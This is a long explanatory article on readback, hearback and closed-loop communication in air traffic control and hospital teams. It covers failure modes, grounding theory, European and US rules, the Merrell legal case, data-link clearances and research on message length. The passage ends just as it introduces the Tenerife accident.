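# Readback, hearback and closed-loop communication: how repeating an instruction catches misunderstanding, and where it fails

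## How a confirmation loop works

In a confirmation loop, one person gives a spoken instruction, the receiver repeats it aloud, and the first person compares the repetition with what they meant to say. Pilots and air traffic controllers do this throughout a flight, and hospital teams do it with drugs, doses and vital signs. The procedure takes a few seconds and needs no equipment. It helps because speakers can't tell from speaking alone what the listener took in. But repetition may not reveal a misunderstanding, because a person can repeat the words correctly and still have the wrong idea of what they mean. A similar problem arises when people hand work to an AI agent (an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps with limited supervision) and the agent describes the task back to them.

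Suppose a controller wants a flight with the call sign ABC to climb to ten thousand feet. US controllers normally pronounce the digits of an altitude separately, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prescribes in *Radio and Interphone Communications*, so the instruction is "ABC, climb and maintain one zero thousand." The pilot answers, "Climb and maintain one zero thousand, ABC." Repeating an instruction to the person who gave it is called a readback. In the next step, the hearback, the controller listens to the readback and corrects any mistakes, though this one has none. The call sign at the end tells the controller which aircraft has accepted the instruction.

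Suppose the pilot instead hears "one one thousand" and reads back "Climb and maintain one one thousand, ABC." A readback that differs from the instruction in a way that matters is a readback error, and this one matters because another aircraft may be flying at eleven thousand feet. A controller who catches the error corrects it in the next turn by saying, "Negative, ABC, climb and maintain one zero thousand." The pilot reads back the corrected altitude and the controller listens again, because the pilot can mishear a correction as easily as the original.

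A hearback error occurs when the sender, here the controller, fails to correct a readback error. The exchange sounds normal, and both sides have some reason to feel sure of themselves, because the pilot has repeated the altitude without objection and the controller has heard the kind of reply they expected. The FAA tells controllers to ensure that the items a pilot reads back are correct, but the same paragraph does not require them to confirm this aloud, so the pilot cannot tell whether a silent controller has checked the readback or missed it. According to SKYbrary's *Read-back or Hear-back* (2024), an entry in an online aviation safety reference, the mistake may then stay hidden until the controller sees on the display that the aircraft has departed from its clearance.

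Monan's study for NASA, *Human Factors in Air-Carrier Operations*, opens with a controller asking a flight where it is going and reminding the crew that their altitude was one zero thousand. The pilot replies that they understood and read back one one thousand. The controller orders a right turn and an immediate descent because of traffic ahead at eleven thousand feet. The pilot's protest is fair, because the crew did everything the procedure asks of a receiver and the controller could have heard the wrong number in the readback.

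### The names in aviation and in medicine

Aviation uses the terms readback and hearback. The instruction is often a clearance, a controller's authorisation for an aircraft to do something under stated conditions. Medicine has its own terms for much the same exchange, and in the United States they usually come from TeamSTEPPS, a teamwork training programme from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). A call-out is an order or finding spoken aloud. According to AHRQ's *Tool: Call-Out*, it informs the whole team at once, but the speaker should direct it to one person by name. A check-back is the receiver's spoken repetition. Closed-loop communication consists of the call-out, the check-back and the sender's confirmation that the check-back is right.

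In one example from AHRQ's *Tool: Check-Back (or Repeat-Back)*, a team member calls out that a patient's blood pressure is falling, "80/48 down from 90/60." A colleague repeats the figures, and the first speaker says "Correct." In another, a nurse takes a telephone order for amoxicillin, enters it in the patient's chart and reads it back to the physician, so the repetition may expose a recording error as well as a mishearing. The spoken "Correct" is the main difference from the radio exchange above, and it means the colleague does not have to interpret silence. Usage varies. AHRQ also uses "check-back" for the whole three-step exchange, and the *TeamSTEPPS Pocket Guide* (2023) counts call-outs, check-backs and a technique for patients called teach-back as methods of closed-loop communication.

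The two fields differ more in what they expect the repetition to achieve. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, defines the readback as a way to obtain "confirmation of correct reception," as quoted by SKYbrary. In the *TeamSTEPPS Pocket Guide*, the purpose of a check-back is to ensure that the receiver has correctly understood the information. Understanding is a much more ambitious goal than reception, yet the receiver does practically the same thing in both cases. Whether a repetition can confirm understanding depends on what has gone wrong.

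### Four kinds of failure

In *Contributing to Discourse* (1989), the Stanford psychologists Clark and Schaefer use a small example to show how many ways a listener can miss a simple remark. Ann says to Bob, "She's leaving," and means that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may be distracted and hear nothing, or he may hear "She's sleeping." He may hear the right words but think that Ann is talking about Diane, or that Connie is leaving her husband. We must also add a later failure, in which Bob understands Ann perfectly and then forgets what she said.

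If the receiver doesn't hear the instruction, no readback comes, and a sender who is waiting for one will notice. The mistake is harder to catch when another aircraft with a similar call sign answers instead, because its crew repeats the instruction correctly and only the call sign reveals the mix-up.

Readback works best against mishearing, which means receiving the wrong words. The pilot who heard "one one thousand" repeats it, and the controller can hear that it differs from the instruction. Confusing ten with eleven thousand feet is so common that *Readback / Hearback*, from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), calls it "classic" (ASRS collects voluntary incident reports from pilots and controllers). To catch the error, the controller still has to be paying attention to the digits.

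Misinterpretation is receiving the right words but taking them to mean something else, and here repetition can do harm by reassuring the sender. In one incident in the ASRS newsletter, a controller gave a crew a heading of 200 degrees shortly after takeoff. The crew took the number for an altitude and read back the correct digits, "Two zero zero," with their call sign. The mistake emerged when the controller questioned the aircraft's altitude. If the crew had answered "climbing to two zero zero," the controller could have caught it at once. Repetition can therefore expose a misinterpretation, but only if it shows something of how the receiver understood the words. A bare echo, which repeats the same or nearly the same words, may not show this.

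The remaining failure occurs after the loop has closed. A pilot correctly reads back a radio frequency, then accidentally dials a different one. A nurse confirms a dose that is right for the patient's blood pressure, which then drops before the drug is ready. Repeating the instruction can't reveal these problems because they haven't happened yet, so other checks are needed between confirmation and action. SKYbrary's *Level Bust*, on flights that miss their cleared altitude, lists interruption and distraction among the contributing factors. It recommends that the crew cross-check the cleared altitude against both the readback and the value set in the aircraft's flight computer.

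All four failures are the receiver's, but senders make mistakes too. A controller may intend to say ten thousand feet, say eleven thousand instead, and hear eleven thousand correctly read back. Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998), in *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors*, call it a "Hearback Error Type II" when the controller fails to notice, and they point out that the hearback also lets controllers check that they gave the instruction correctly. To catch the mistake, the controller has to compare the readback with the plan, because the readback will match the words the controller remembers saying.

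### Grounding

Clark and Schaefer's account of ordinary conversation explains fairly well why a listener's reply matters. It starts from common ground, the beliefs and assumptions that people in a conversation share and take each other to share. In most models of discourse, they argue, a remark enters common ground as soon as someone utters it in the right context, or at least unless there is evidence of trouble. They think a contribution takes two phases. In the presentation, the speaker offers an utterance for the partner to consider. In the acceptance, the partner gives evidence of having understood it, and the two of them sort out any difficulty. In one of their recordings, a man asks, "how much does Norman get off," and hears "pardon" in reply. On their account, he has uttered a question but has not yet managed to ask one. He repeats it, and the answer, "oh, only Friday and Monday,"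 gives him grounds to think that he has now asked it.

Grounding is the process by which a speaker and partner both come to believe that the partner has understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes." This standard, called the grounding criterion, does not require certainty. Some such standard is unavoidable, because the other person may mishear a reply too, so each reply would seem to need a reply of its own, without end. Traum, in *On Clark and Schaefer's Contribution Model and its applicability to Human-Computer Collaboration*, cites a proof by Halpern and Moses that no number of acknowledgements can guarantee perfect mutual belief in a noisy environment. Clark and Schaefer argue that the replies can end because people expect each one to need weaker evidence than the one before it. In one of their recordings, a speaker gives a book number, "F six two."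 The other repeats it, the first says "yes," and the second says thank you and moves on.

That exchange, from a collection of everyday British conversations, has the three steps of a closed loop. A formal procedure adds a fixed standard of evidence that the message was understood. Without one, people try to keep their joint effort low, and they may disagree about when they have done enough. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) imagine a father teaching a game to his five-year-old son. The son is satisfied that he has understood, but the father still has serious doubts. When a rule requires a readback, the receiver, who may be confident but wrong, no longer makes this judgement.

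A confirmation loop matters most when the receiver is confident but wrong. Clark and Schaefer distinguish four states that listeners may believe they are in after a remark: they did not notice it, they noticed it but did not hear it correctly, they heard it correctly, or they understood what the speaker meant. A pilot who knows that part of a transmission was unclear can say "say again." A pilot who mistakes "one zero" for "one one" believes he heard correctly and has no reason to ask, so a controller who listens only for signs of trouble will hear none. Clark and Brennan argue that people who relied only on such negative evidence would often accept things with little justification, and that in practice people look for positive evidence of understanding.

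Clark and Schaefer list five main types of such evidence and grade them "roughly from weakest to strongest." The first is continued attention. The second is starting a relevant next contribution, such as answering a question, and the third is acknowledgement, such as a nod or an "uh huh." The fourth is demonstration, in which the listener shows what they have understood, for example by paraphrasing it. The strongest is display, in which the listener repeats verbatim all or part of what the speaker said.

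In the FAA's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2026), "roger" means only that the speaker has received all of the last transmission, not that they have understood it. It also gives the controller no words to compare with the original instruction. A pilot who heard eleven thousand instead of ten could sincerely say "roger". "Acknowledge" is a request to confirm that the message was both received and understood, but a person who has misunderstood without knowing it will confirm that too.

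An echo is a display, which the 1989 list puts at the top, and for some content it deserves that place. Clark and Brennan observe that people need to get the exact words right for telephone numbers, addresses and the like, and habitually repeat them verbatim. An altitude is content of this sort. Traum objects that demonstration is usually better evidence, because it shows some understanding, while display shows only perception. He seems to be right about misinterpretation, and one of Clark and Schaefer's own examples supports him. Someone asks who evaluates a property and is told that the building society's surveyor does. "No," says the first speaker, who wanted to know who decides the price at which it will go on the market. The answer revealed a misunderstanding that would have gone unnoticed if the second speaker had only repeated the question, even perfectly.

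A correct next action is harder to rank as evidence of understanding. Its equivalent in conversation is a relevant next contribution, which is second from the bottom in the 1989 grading, yet Clark and Brennan describe the relevant next turn as ordinarily "an excellent piece of positive evidence." Traum is more doubtful, because the listener might have taken the same step without registering the remark at all. The strength of the evidence depends largely on whether a receiver who misunderstood would have acted differently. A crew that begins to climb after an instruction to climb to ten thousand feet has shown very little about the altitude it heard, since a crew that heard eleven thousand would begin in the same way. Levelling off at ten thousand would settle the matter, but a controller who waits for that may learn of a mistake only as the aircraft passes through its assigned altitude. A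 readback gives the controller time to correct the number before that happens.

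## What pilots must read back, and who answers for a mistake

Many aircraft may share one radio frequency, and only one person can usefully speak on it at a time. If crews repeated every word they heard, controllers would have less time to give instructions. Aviation authorities therefore require crews to repeat only certain items and accept a shorter answer to the rest. The required items differ between authorities. In the 1990s, American officials argued over whether a pilot who reads back the wrong clearance and hears no correction has still broken the rules.

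### The international and European rules

Flight crews and airfield vehicle drivers must read back the safety-related parts of clearances and instructions. This is how a 2025 paper on the website of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) summarises the basic requirement, which ICAO sets in paragraph 3.7.3 of Annex 11, its standards for air traffic services. ICAO repeats the requirement in its procedures manual, PANS-ATM (Doc 4444).

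The European Union's version is SERA.8015, a rule in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012). The Commission has amended the regulation several times, most recently with effect from 1 May 2025. Crews must read back the safety-related parts of instructions that controllers give by voice, and the Commission lists items that they must always repeat. Most of these are numbers or runway names, for which an exact repetition is good evidence that the crew heard correctly.

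The Commission's second group covers other clearances and instructions, including conditional clearances and taxi instructions. Crews may read these back or acknowledge them, as long as the acknowledgement makes clear that they have understood and will comply. The two groups overlap. "Behind the landing aircraft, line up" is a conditional clearance, but it also sends an aircraft onto a runway, so the crew has to read it back. A crew that repeated only "line up" would omit the condition that keeps it off the runway while the other aircraft lands. The Commission allows such conditions on an active runway only if the controller and the pilot can both see the other aircraft. The controller must state the condition before the clearance and briefly repeat it afterwards.

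SERA.8015 also requires the controller to listen to the readback (the hearback), check that the crew has acknowledged the instruction correctly, and act immediately on any discrepancy. In January 2024 the Commission extended the readback requirement to vehicle drivers and the listening requirement to the controllers who talk to them. The version of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) that the United Kingdom kept after leaving the EU has the same list for pilots but no paragraphs on drivers.

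### The narrower American rule

Pilots in the United States have fewer items to repeat and a weaker duty to repeat them. The binding regulation, eCFR's *§ 91.123 Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, requires them to follow clearances and to ask for clarification when they are uncertain. The advice on readback is in guidance, chiefly the FAA's *Aeronautical Information Manual* (2026), or AIM, whose current edition took effect on 9 July 2026. Under its *Section 4. ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation*, pilots in the air "should" read back altitudes, vectors (assigned headings) and runway assignments. They should add their call sign and keep altitudes and vectors in the order the controller gave them, which makes the readback easier to check. They should leave out altitudes printed on their charts unless the controller has stated them.

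The wording is stronger for aircraft on the ground, where a misunderstanding can put two of them on the same runway, as at Tenerife in 1977. The FAA's *AIM* (2023) states that pilots who receive taxi instructions should "always" read back the runway assignment, any clearance to enter a specific runway, and any instruction to hold short of a runway (stop before it) or to line up and wait on it.

Unlike pilots, who work from advice, controllers must follow orders, set out in a separate document, FAA Order JO 7110.65. Its *Section 4. Radio and Interphone Communications* requires them to check what pilots read back, obtain an acknowledgement of every clearance and instruction, and obtain a readback of every hold-short instruction. A controller writing in AVweb's *Hear Back, Read Back* describes the effect on pilots: "We either satisfy the above, or we need to pester you until we do."

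| Item in the instruction | European rule | US guidance to pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Route clearance | Always read back | Not listed as an item |
| Hold short of a runway | Always | Always; the controller must obtain it |
| Enter a runway | Always | Always |
| Take off or land | Always | Should include the runway |
| Altitude or flight level | Always | Should, when airborne |
| Heading | Always | Should, when airborne |
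| Speed | Always | Not listed |
| Altimeter setting (the air pressure that the crew sets so that the altimeter reads correctly) | Always | Not listed |
| Transponder code (four digits that identify the aircraft on the controller's display) | Always | Not listed |
| New radio channel | Always | Not listed |
| Transition level (where a descending crew changes to the local pressure setting) | Always | Not listed |

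Suppose a controller tells a crew to slow to 180 knots and the pilot hears 160. In Europe the pilot has to read back the speed, so he will say "one six zero" and an attentive controller will catch the error. An American pilot can comply with the Aeronautical Information Manual (AIM) by answering with only a call sign and "wilco". Many American pilots will repeat the speed anyway, but controllers aren't instructed to insist on it.

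The FAA asks for less because of radio congestion. The FAA's *Pilot Responsibility for Compliance With Air Traffic Control Clearances and Instructions* (1999) argues that full readbacks can improve safety when radio traffic is fairly light but can be harmful when it is concentrated. The worry is reasonable, since a long readback may delay an urgent instruction or block another crew's call. But a pilot can also easily miss a number or take another flight's clearance on a busy frequency, so the FAA's argument is a better case for short readbacks than for leaving out the numbers.

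### Roger, wilco, affirm and say again

When pilots do not repeat an instruction, they usually answer with a standard word or phrase. "Wilco", short for "will comply", means the pilot has received the message, understands it and will do what it requires. "Affirm" means yes; American pilots also say "affirmative". "Say again" asks the other person to repeat all or part of the last transmission.

Under the European rule for the second group of instructions, "wilco" is enough but "roger" alone is not, because "roger" acknowledges only receipt. But "wilco" is no better than "roger" for catching a mishearing, since neither gives the controller a number to check. "Affirm" has a similar weakness when the controller asks a leading question. If the controller says "Confirm one eight zero knots?" and the pilot answers "affirm", only the controller has said the number.

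"Roger" is harmless when the pilot also reads back the instruction. The FAA's *Section 4. ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation* (2015), from an older edition of the AIM, includes the model reply "November Five Charlie Tango, roger, cleared to land runway nine left". The controller can check only the call sign and the last six words. Another model reply, "Climbing to Flight Level three three zero, United Twelve", also includes the verb, which was missing when the crew in the ASRS newsletter mistook a heading for an altitude.

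### Captain Merrell's climb

On 19 June 1994 Captain Richard Merrell took off from the Los Angeles area in Northwest Flight 1024. A controller cleared him to 17,000 feet and he read the altitude back correctly. About a minute later the controller cleared American Flight 94 to 23,000 feet. Merrell thought the instruction was for him and read it back at the same moment as the American crew.

When two transmissions overlap, the controller usually hears a loud buzz or a fragment of the blocked message. According to Judge Garland in *FAA v. NTSB* (1999), this overlap was apparently so exact that the controller heard only the American crew's correct reply. Merrell heard no objection and began to climb. The controller noticed the climb and told him to return to 17,000 feet, but before he could comply, he had reached 18,200 feet and lost the required separation from other traffic.

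The FAA, which both employs controllers and regulates pilots, found that Merrell had violated § 91.123 by flying contrary to an instruction and by following a clearance meant for another pilot. It waived any penalty because he had promptly filed an incident report, so the dispute was only about whether he had committed a violation. An administrative law judge agreed with the FAA, but in 1997 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears pilots' appeals, reversed that decision and dismissed the case.

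Merrell argued that controllers have to correct wrong readbacks, so a pilot who gives one and hears nothing may reasonably take the silence as agreement. The Board accepted this, reasoning that even careful people mishear things and no regulation can stop them. It would therefore excuse a pilot who misheard an instruction without being careless, took all prudent steps to expose the mistake, such as reading the clearance back, and acted only after hearing no correction.

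The FAA replied that a pilot's first duty is to listen. If the radio works and the controller speaks clearly, a pilot who gets the instruction wrong is presumed to have been inattentive unless he can offer another explanation. Saying that he misheard is not enough, because that only restates the mistake. The FAA argued that without this presumption, any pilot could escape responsibility by claiming not to have heard.

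Both sides could cite the radio in their favor. It failed to carry Merrell's readback, but it had clearly delivered the controller's instruction to American, as Merrell conceded after listening to the tape. The FAA assigns responsibility to whoever was the "initiating or principal cause" of an error, which in this case was the pilot, who had misheard. The Board cared more about what he did after the error, and by that standard he had done what he could to check the instruction by reading it back.

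The Board had been inconsistent in earlier cases, in which controllers did receive the faulty readback. In *Swafford* (1994), it upheld two pilots' violations but reduced their penalties because the controller should have corrected them. In *Atkins*, the same year, it said it would excuse the violation itself. It went further in *Rolund*, excusing a pilot who missed the altitude in a clearance and correctly read back a different part, because the controller should have asked about the missing item.

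On 1 April 1999, a week before the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard Merrell's case, the FAA published an interpretive rule, a formal statement of how it interprets an existing regulation. In it, the FAA states that a readback "does not shift full responsibility to air traffic control". A readback may reduce the pilot's penalty if the controller reasonably should have corrected the error. The controller remains responsible for a misunderstanding that begins with an ambiguous clearance or misleading wording.

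### The court's decision and the objections to it

The D.C. Circuit ruled for the FAA in September 1999. By law the Board had to follow the FAA's reasonable interpretations of its own regulations, so the judges did not have to decide which policy was better. Garland compares the FAA's approach to traffic law, under which brake failure may excuse a driver who runs a red light but failing to see the light will not. He accepts that the FAA's policy is "harsh" and says he cannot call the Board's view unreasonable either.

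Merrell had also argued that the regulation tells uncertain pilots to seek clarification, and that they do this by reading back. The court distinguished a readback from a request for clarification. A pilot who requests clarification is entitled to a spoken answer and must keep asking until one comes, but a controller need not reply to a correct readback, so silence does not confirm that the pilot heard correctly. In the court's view this supported the FAA, because a pilot who cannot rely on a readback to catch a mistake has more reason to listen carefully the first time.

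That may be sound law, but it offers little to a pilot who is wrong without knowing it. AVweb's *The Pilot's Lounge #9* points out that such a pilot is not uncertain, so the duty to ask for clarification never arises for the people who most need it. They depend on the hearback, even though the FAA told them not to.

Pilots' organisations made broader objections. In its *Letter to FAA Administrator Garvey regarding responsibility for compliance with ATC clearances*, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association complained that the FAA was absolving itself of responsibility for detecting errors between pilots and controllers. This was an overstatement, since the order requiring controllers to check readbacks remained in force. But the association had identified a real imbalance, because the FAA takes enforcement action against the pilot and also employs the controller. Writing for the airline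 pilots' union, Steenblik (2002) argued that the rule had taken away pilots' right to a hearing before an impartial judge.

In January 2000 the NTSB (2000) vacated its earlier rulings in Merrell's favor. Its vice chairman, Francis, concurred "reluctantly" because he expected the outcome to reduce communication between pilots and controllers and make flying less safe. Merrell had told the court that pilots would carry on as before whatever it decided. His prediction seems more plausible, because pilots still have good reasons to read instructions back. A readback can prevent a dangerous mistake or reduce a penalty, even if it does not clear them of blame.

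The legal basis of the decision has since changed. Until Congress passed the Pilot's Bill of Rights in 2012, the statute made the Board "bound by" the FAA's valid interpretations, as Shackelford's *NTSB No Longer Bound by FAA's Choice of Sanction* explains. A pilot in Merrell's position today could therefore ask the Board to review the FAA's interpretation afresh. However, § 91.123 still requires pilots to comply with clearances, and the Act did not make a readback a defence. A US pilot who makes a mistake like Merrell's should still expect to be held responsible, with the controller's silence counting mainly towards a lighter penalty.

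### Instructions sent as text

Controllers can also send clearances as text, using controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC). The message appears on a cockpit screen, and instead of repeating it the crew selects a reply, typically WILCO, or UNABLE if they cannot comply. Under SERA.8015, crews do not have to read back a CPDLC message by voice unless the local air traffic service provider specifies otherwise, but the European Commission requires them to keep listening to the voice channel.

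If the purpose of a readback is to confirm correct reception, dropping it for text messages makes sense. A crew cannot mishear a number that it reads from a screen. Two crews talking at once cannot block a text message, and a clearance addressed to one aircraft does not normally appear in another. Merrell would never have seen the American flight's clearance to 23,000 feet if it had been sent by text. The text also stays available after the crew replies, so a pilot who forgets the altitude can look it up.

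A WILCO reply does not show whether the pilot has misinterpreted the message. Suppose the message is "AT 1430 CLIMB TO FL350", an instruction to wait until 14:30 and then climb to about 35,000 feet. One pilot reads it properly and plans to wait. Another notices the new level but misses the time, and prepares to climb at once. Both send WILCO. On the radio, the second pilot might well have said "climbing flight level three five zero", and the missing time would have given the controller a chance to step in. A readback would not always reveal the mistake, because a pilot can repeat the whole clearance and still climb too early. With WILCO, the controller has no chance to notice it until the aircraft starts to climb.

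The controller also loses a check on their own mistakes. A controller who means to send an aircraft to 33,000 feet but selects 35,000 will get a WILCO for 35,000, with no spoken number to compare with the plan, and has to reread the message to catch the slip. The crew can still read the right level and enter the wrong one in the flight computer, as it can after a correct spoken readback.

The net effect is harder to judge. The reduction in mishearing follows almost directly from replacing speech with text, but researchers would have to measure how often crews misread conditions, and data link makes that more difficult. Researchers can count the wrong readbacks in a radio recording, including those that controllers missed. But a CPDLC log contains the same WILCO whether or not the crew understood the message, so a misreading comes to light only if the aircraft does something unexpected or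 the crew reports it.

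## Wording an instruction so that it can be repeated correctly

A crew can reread a text message, but it has to remember a spoken instruction until the pilot has repeated it. Controllers can make this easier by saying less at a time and using words and numbers that are hard to confuse. Researchers have studied message length in radio recordings, simulators and the laboratory. They have done less research on how to pronounce numbers, and much of the evidence for avoiding ambiguous words comes from accidents and incident reports.

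### Counting message elements

In *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (1994), Kim Cardosi, a researcher at the US Department of Transportation, measured the length of an instruction by counting its message elements. An element is one piece of information that the pilot has to remember, and so one opportunity for error. The call sign doesn't count, because it is there to get the pilot's attention. Cardosi counts two elements in "cleared to land runway two niner", the permission to land and the runway number. Adding "left" makes three, because the pilot could land on 29 right by mistake.

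The count also depends on what the pilot already knows. If an aircraft at 10,000 feet is told to climb to 12,000, the new altitude is the only element, because a pilot who hears it correctly knows to climb. "Turn left heading 120" has two elements, because the pilot could also reach that heading by turning right. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993), an earlier study of the controllers who handle aircraft between airports, gives both examples. Cardosi accepts that any such count is arbitrary. For example, a radio frequency counts as one element, although it is probably harder to remember than a left turn.

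Taxi instructions can quickly become long. In the tower recordings, a controller told a crew returning to the gate with a generator problem to taxi down the runway, turn left at Dixie, join taxiway November and follow it to Tango. On the way, they had to hold short of runway 27 right. Cardosi counts seven elements but does not list them. They are most likely left, Dixie, November, Tango, hold short, 27 and right. The crew would not need to remember "taxi down the runway" if they had to do that anyway to reach Dixie.

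The controller could have split this into two transmissions. The first, "Taxi down the runway, turn left at Dixie, join November", has three elements. The second, sent after the readback, has the other four: "Continue on November to Tango, hold short of runway two seven right". Both are easy to repeat, but if another call blocks the second, the crew will be taxiing towards a runway without an instruction to hold short of it. Moving the hold-short instruction to the first transmission removes that danger, but gives it six elements and leaves only Tango for the second. A controller splitting an instruction has to consider which part the crew could safely miss, as well as how many elements each part contains.

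### Length and errors in radio recordings

For the 1993 study, a former controller and three pilots analysed 47 hours of tape from eight US en route centres, containing 3,576 clearances. Almost half had one element and another 30% had two. Cardosi counted a miscommunication whenever a pilot made a readback error or asked the controller to repeat something. Miscommunications occurred in 1 to 3% of clearances with one to four elements, and in 8% of those with five or more. These longer clearances were about 4% of the total but accounted for 26% of the readback errors.

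Some of these figures rest on very few cases. The 26% is seven of 27 readback errors. Cardosi also reports that the error rate doubled from 0.7% with three elements to 1.4% with four, but there were only three errors at each length. The difference in miscommunications was statistically significant and is more reliable, because it also includes 51 requests for repeats.

A message's complexity, and whether pilots expect it, may matter as well as its length. Five of the 27 errors involved crossing restrictions, which tell a crew to pass a particular point at a particular altitude. These messages contained five elements on average, and pilots may find them hard because they are complicated as well as long. In the tower study, miscommunications followed only 1.4% of messages with six elements, perhaps because pilots close to a runway can anticipate much of what they will hear. Cardosi expects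 long messages to cause less trouble when pilots are prepared for them, and so advises a four-element maximum only for unexpected en route transmissions.

In one exchange on the en route tapes, a controller started to give a heading, corrected it to 180, named an airway to intercept, told the pilot to resume his own navigation and cleared him to descend to 12,000 feet. The pilot read back a heading of 120 and asked whether the altitude was sixteen or twelve thousand. He had apparently carried the "one two" of the altitude over to the heading. The self-correction can't have helped, because it made the message longer even though the pilot did not need to remember the word "correction".

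Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot Readback Performance*, analysed 51 hours of busy radio traffic that five en route centres recorded in 2006. They thought that Cardosi's count understated how much pilots have to remember, since a pilot can get any digit of a frequency wrong. They gave a point to each digit and each important word, and also counted topics, such as altitude, heading or speed. The three measures give quite different results for the same instruction.

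| Instruction | Elements (Cardosi) | Points (Prinzo and colleagues) | Topics (Prinzo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly heading 090 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Turn left heading 090 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Climb and maintain 12,000 feet | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Contact Minneapolis Center 118.8 | 1, or 2 if the centre is new to the crew | 6 | 1 |

Most of the 71% of readbacks that Prinzo and colleagues classed as faulty only left something out, nearly always a word such as "point" in a radio frequency, and the meaning was still clear. Only 4.0% of the 3,799 readbacks contained a wrong or transposed item. In Cardosi's earlier study, errors followed fewer than 1% of clearances, but the higher figure does not show that pilots had become worse. The later recordings all came from busy periods, and the coding was strict enough to count "nineteen zip" for 119.0 as an error. Pilots had become more thorough, reading back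 81% of messages in full, compared with 71% in the earlier study.

The simplest measure, the number of topics in a message, was the most useful. Prinzo and colleagues found that readback errors became more common once a message covered two or more topics. The point score predicted omissions, but in the main analysis it had no significant effect on readback errors. They recommend no more than three topics in a transmission, and a separate transmission for any route clearance. This limit is similar to Cardosi's for simple instructions but looser for crossing restrictions, since three of those would count as three topics but about fifteen elements.

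### Length and memory in the laboratory

Recordings can't fully separate the effect of an instruction's length from the effect of the circumstances in which controllers give long instructions. The psychologists Immanuel Barshi and Alice Healy studied length with a simplified navigation task, in which participants received instructions such as "turn left two squares, climb up one level" and followed them by clicking on a set of grids that represented a three-dimensional space.

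Healy and Schneider (2000), in *Comprehension of Navigation Directions*, describe a version they ran with Barshi on 48 college students. Each student received 72 messages of one to six commands. Half the students heard the messages and half read them, and half of each group repeated them aloud before following them. Accuracy fell as the messages got longer, most sharply between three commands and four. Doubling the number of words in each command, from "left two" to "turn left two squares", made no difference overall. This fits the finding from the 2006 recordings that the number of topics affects readback errors more than the number of words and digits does.

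In a later experiment with the same task, another 48 students all repeated the messages they heard. They made at least one mistake in about 1% of messages with one command, 4% with two, 17% with three, 35% with four, 58% with five and 69% with six. Professional pilots, who have training and the context of a flight to help them make sense of the numbers they hear, do far better. The steady rise in errors with message length is more relevant to aviation than the rates themselves.

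The students who repeated the messages in the 2000 experiment also followed them less accurately than those who stayed silent. With spoken messages, this happened only when there were four or more commands. Healy and Schneider think that saying part of a message aloud interferes with memory for the rest. If they are right, a readback can weaken the memory it is meant to check. The experiment had no controller to correct mistakes, so it measured a drawback of repetition without its main benefit and is not a good argument for dropping readbacks. Healy and Schneider conclude that people who give instructions should limit the number of commands when they require a readback.

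### Digits or groups

US controllers once had to say the altitude 17,000 feet as "one seven thousand", on the assumption that separate digits are easier to make out in a noisy cockpit. Many controllers thought "seventeen thousand" was easier to remember. In the 1990s the FAA changed its handbook to let them add the grouped form after the digits. *Say Again?* notes that there was no direct scientific evidence that grouping helped.

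Judith Bürki-Cohen tested different ways of saying numbers in clearances with 24 airline pilots, who each had at least 3,000 flight hours. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Studies Investigate the Role of Memory In the Interaction Between Pilots And Air Traffic Controllers* (1998), the pilots listened to recorded clearances with three, four or five pieces of information. They read each one back and set the values on a mock control panel, without taking notes. The recordings gave numbers digit by digit, in groups, or, for altitudes and frequencies, in both forms ("one six thousand, that's sixteen thousand").

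Across all types of information, pilots got no more than 4.2% of items wrong, whatever the clearance's length and format. Grouping did not generally help. For altimeter settings given in groups, errors, omitted readbacks and requests for repeats together rose to 13.59% as the clearances grew longer. Only speeds seemed slightly easier for pilots to handle in groups. Bürki-Cohen suggests this is because pilots in the experiment always heard headings digit by digit, so "two thirty" could only be a speed.

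Bürki-Cohen found support for giving a number twice, but suspected that the repetition might help whatever the format. If so, saying "one six thousand" twice might work just as well, but the experiment did not test this. *Improving Pilot/Air Traffic Control Voice Communication in General Aviation* reports only limited evidence that grouping numbers improved private pilots' memory, from a flight simulator experiment in which 12 pilots heard grouped numbers and 12 heard separate digits.

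### Shorter messages on a busy frequency

Bürki-Cohen also warns controllers that giving more than three numbers at once may not save time, because pilots will make mistakes or ask for repeats. The warning about mistakes is well supported, but the claim about time is more doubtful. In *The Influence of ATC Message Length and Timing on Pilot Communication*, Morrow and Rodvold (1993) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator while receiving either one message with four commands or two messages with two commands each. Readback errors followed 18% of the long messages and 8% of the pairs of short ones. Splitting the long messages also reduced requests for clarification from 65% to 33%. However, pilots and controllers talked more overall with the paired messages, because each message needed its own readback.

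Cardosi's figures are consistent with this. Splitting 100 long clearances adds 100 exchanges, but only about eight of the original clearances would have led to a miscommunication. Splitting therefore probably uses more airtime overall, and the reason to do it is to reduce the risk of a dangerous mistake. The drawbacks may be greater in practice than in Morrow and Rodvold's simulator, which had no other aircraft on the frequency. Each extra transmission makes other crews wait and creates another chance for two calls to overlap, as they did in Captain Merrell's case.

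The timing of the two messages may matter too. Of the problems that pilots had with the first short message, 84% emerged only after they had read back the next one. They had usually repeated its commands correctly and then forgotten some of them. When they asked the controller to confirm a wrong value, it contained digits from the later message 42% of the time. Morrow and Rodvold found no fewer problems when the gap between messages was longer, but they had not varied the gap systematically, so the best interval remains uncertain. The pilots were also flying alone, and a two-person crew would probably cope better because one pilot can carry out the instruction while the other handles the radio.

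### Tenerife and the word "take-off"

Even a short message can be dangerous if its words have two meanings. Flight Safety Foundation (1995) describes Grayson and Billings's ten categories of radio problems, at least three of which concern language, including ambiguous phraseology. The best-known example comes from the Spanish island of Tenerife.

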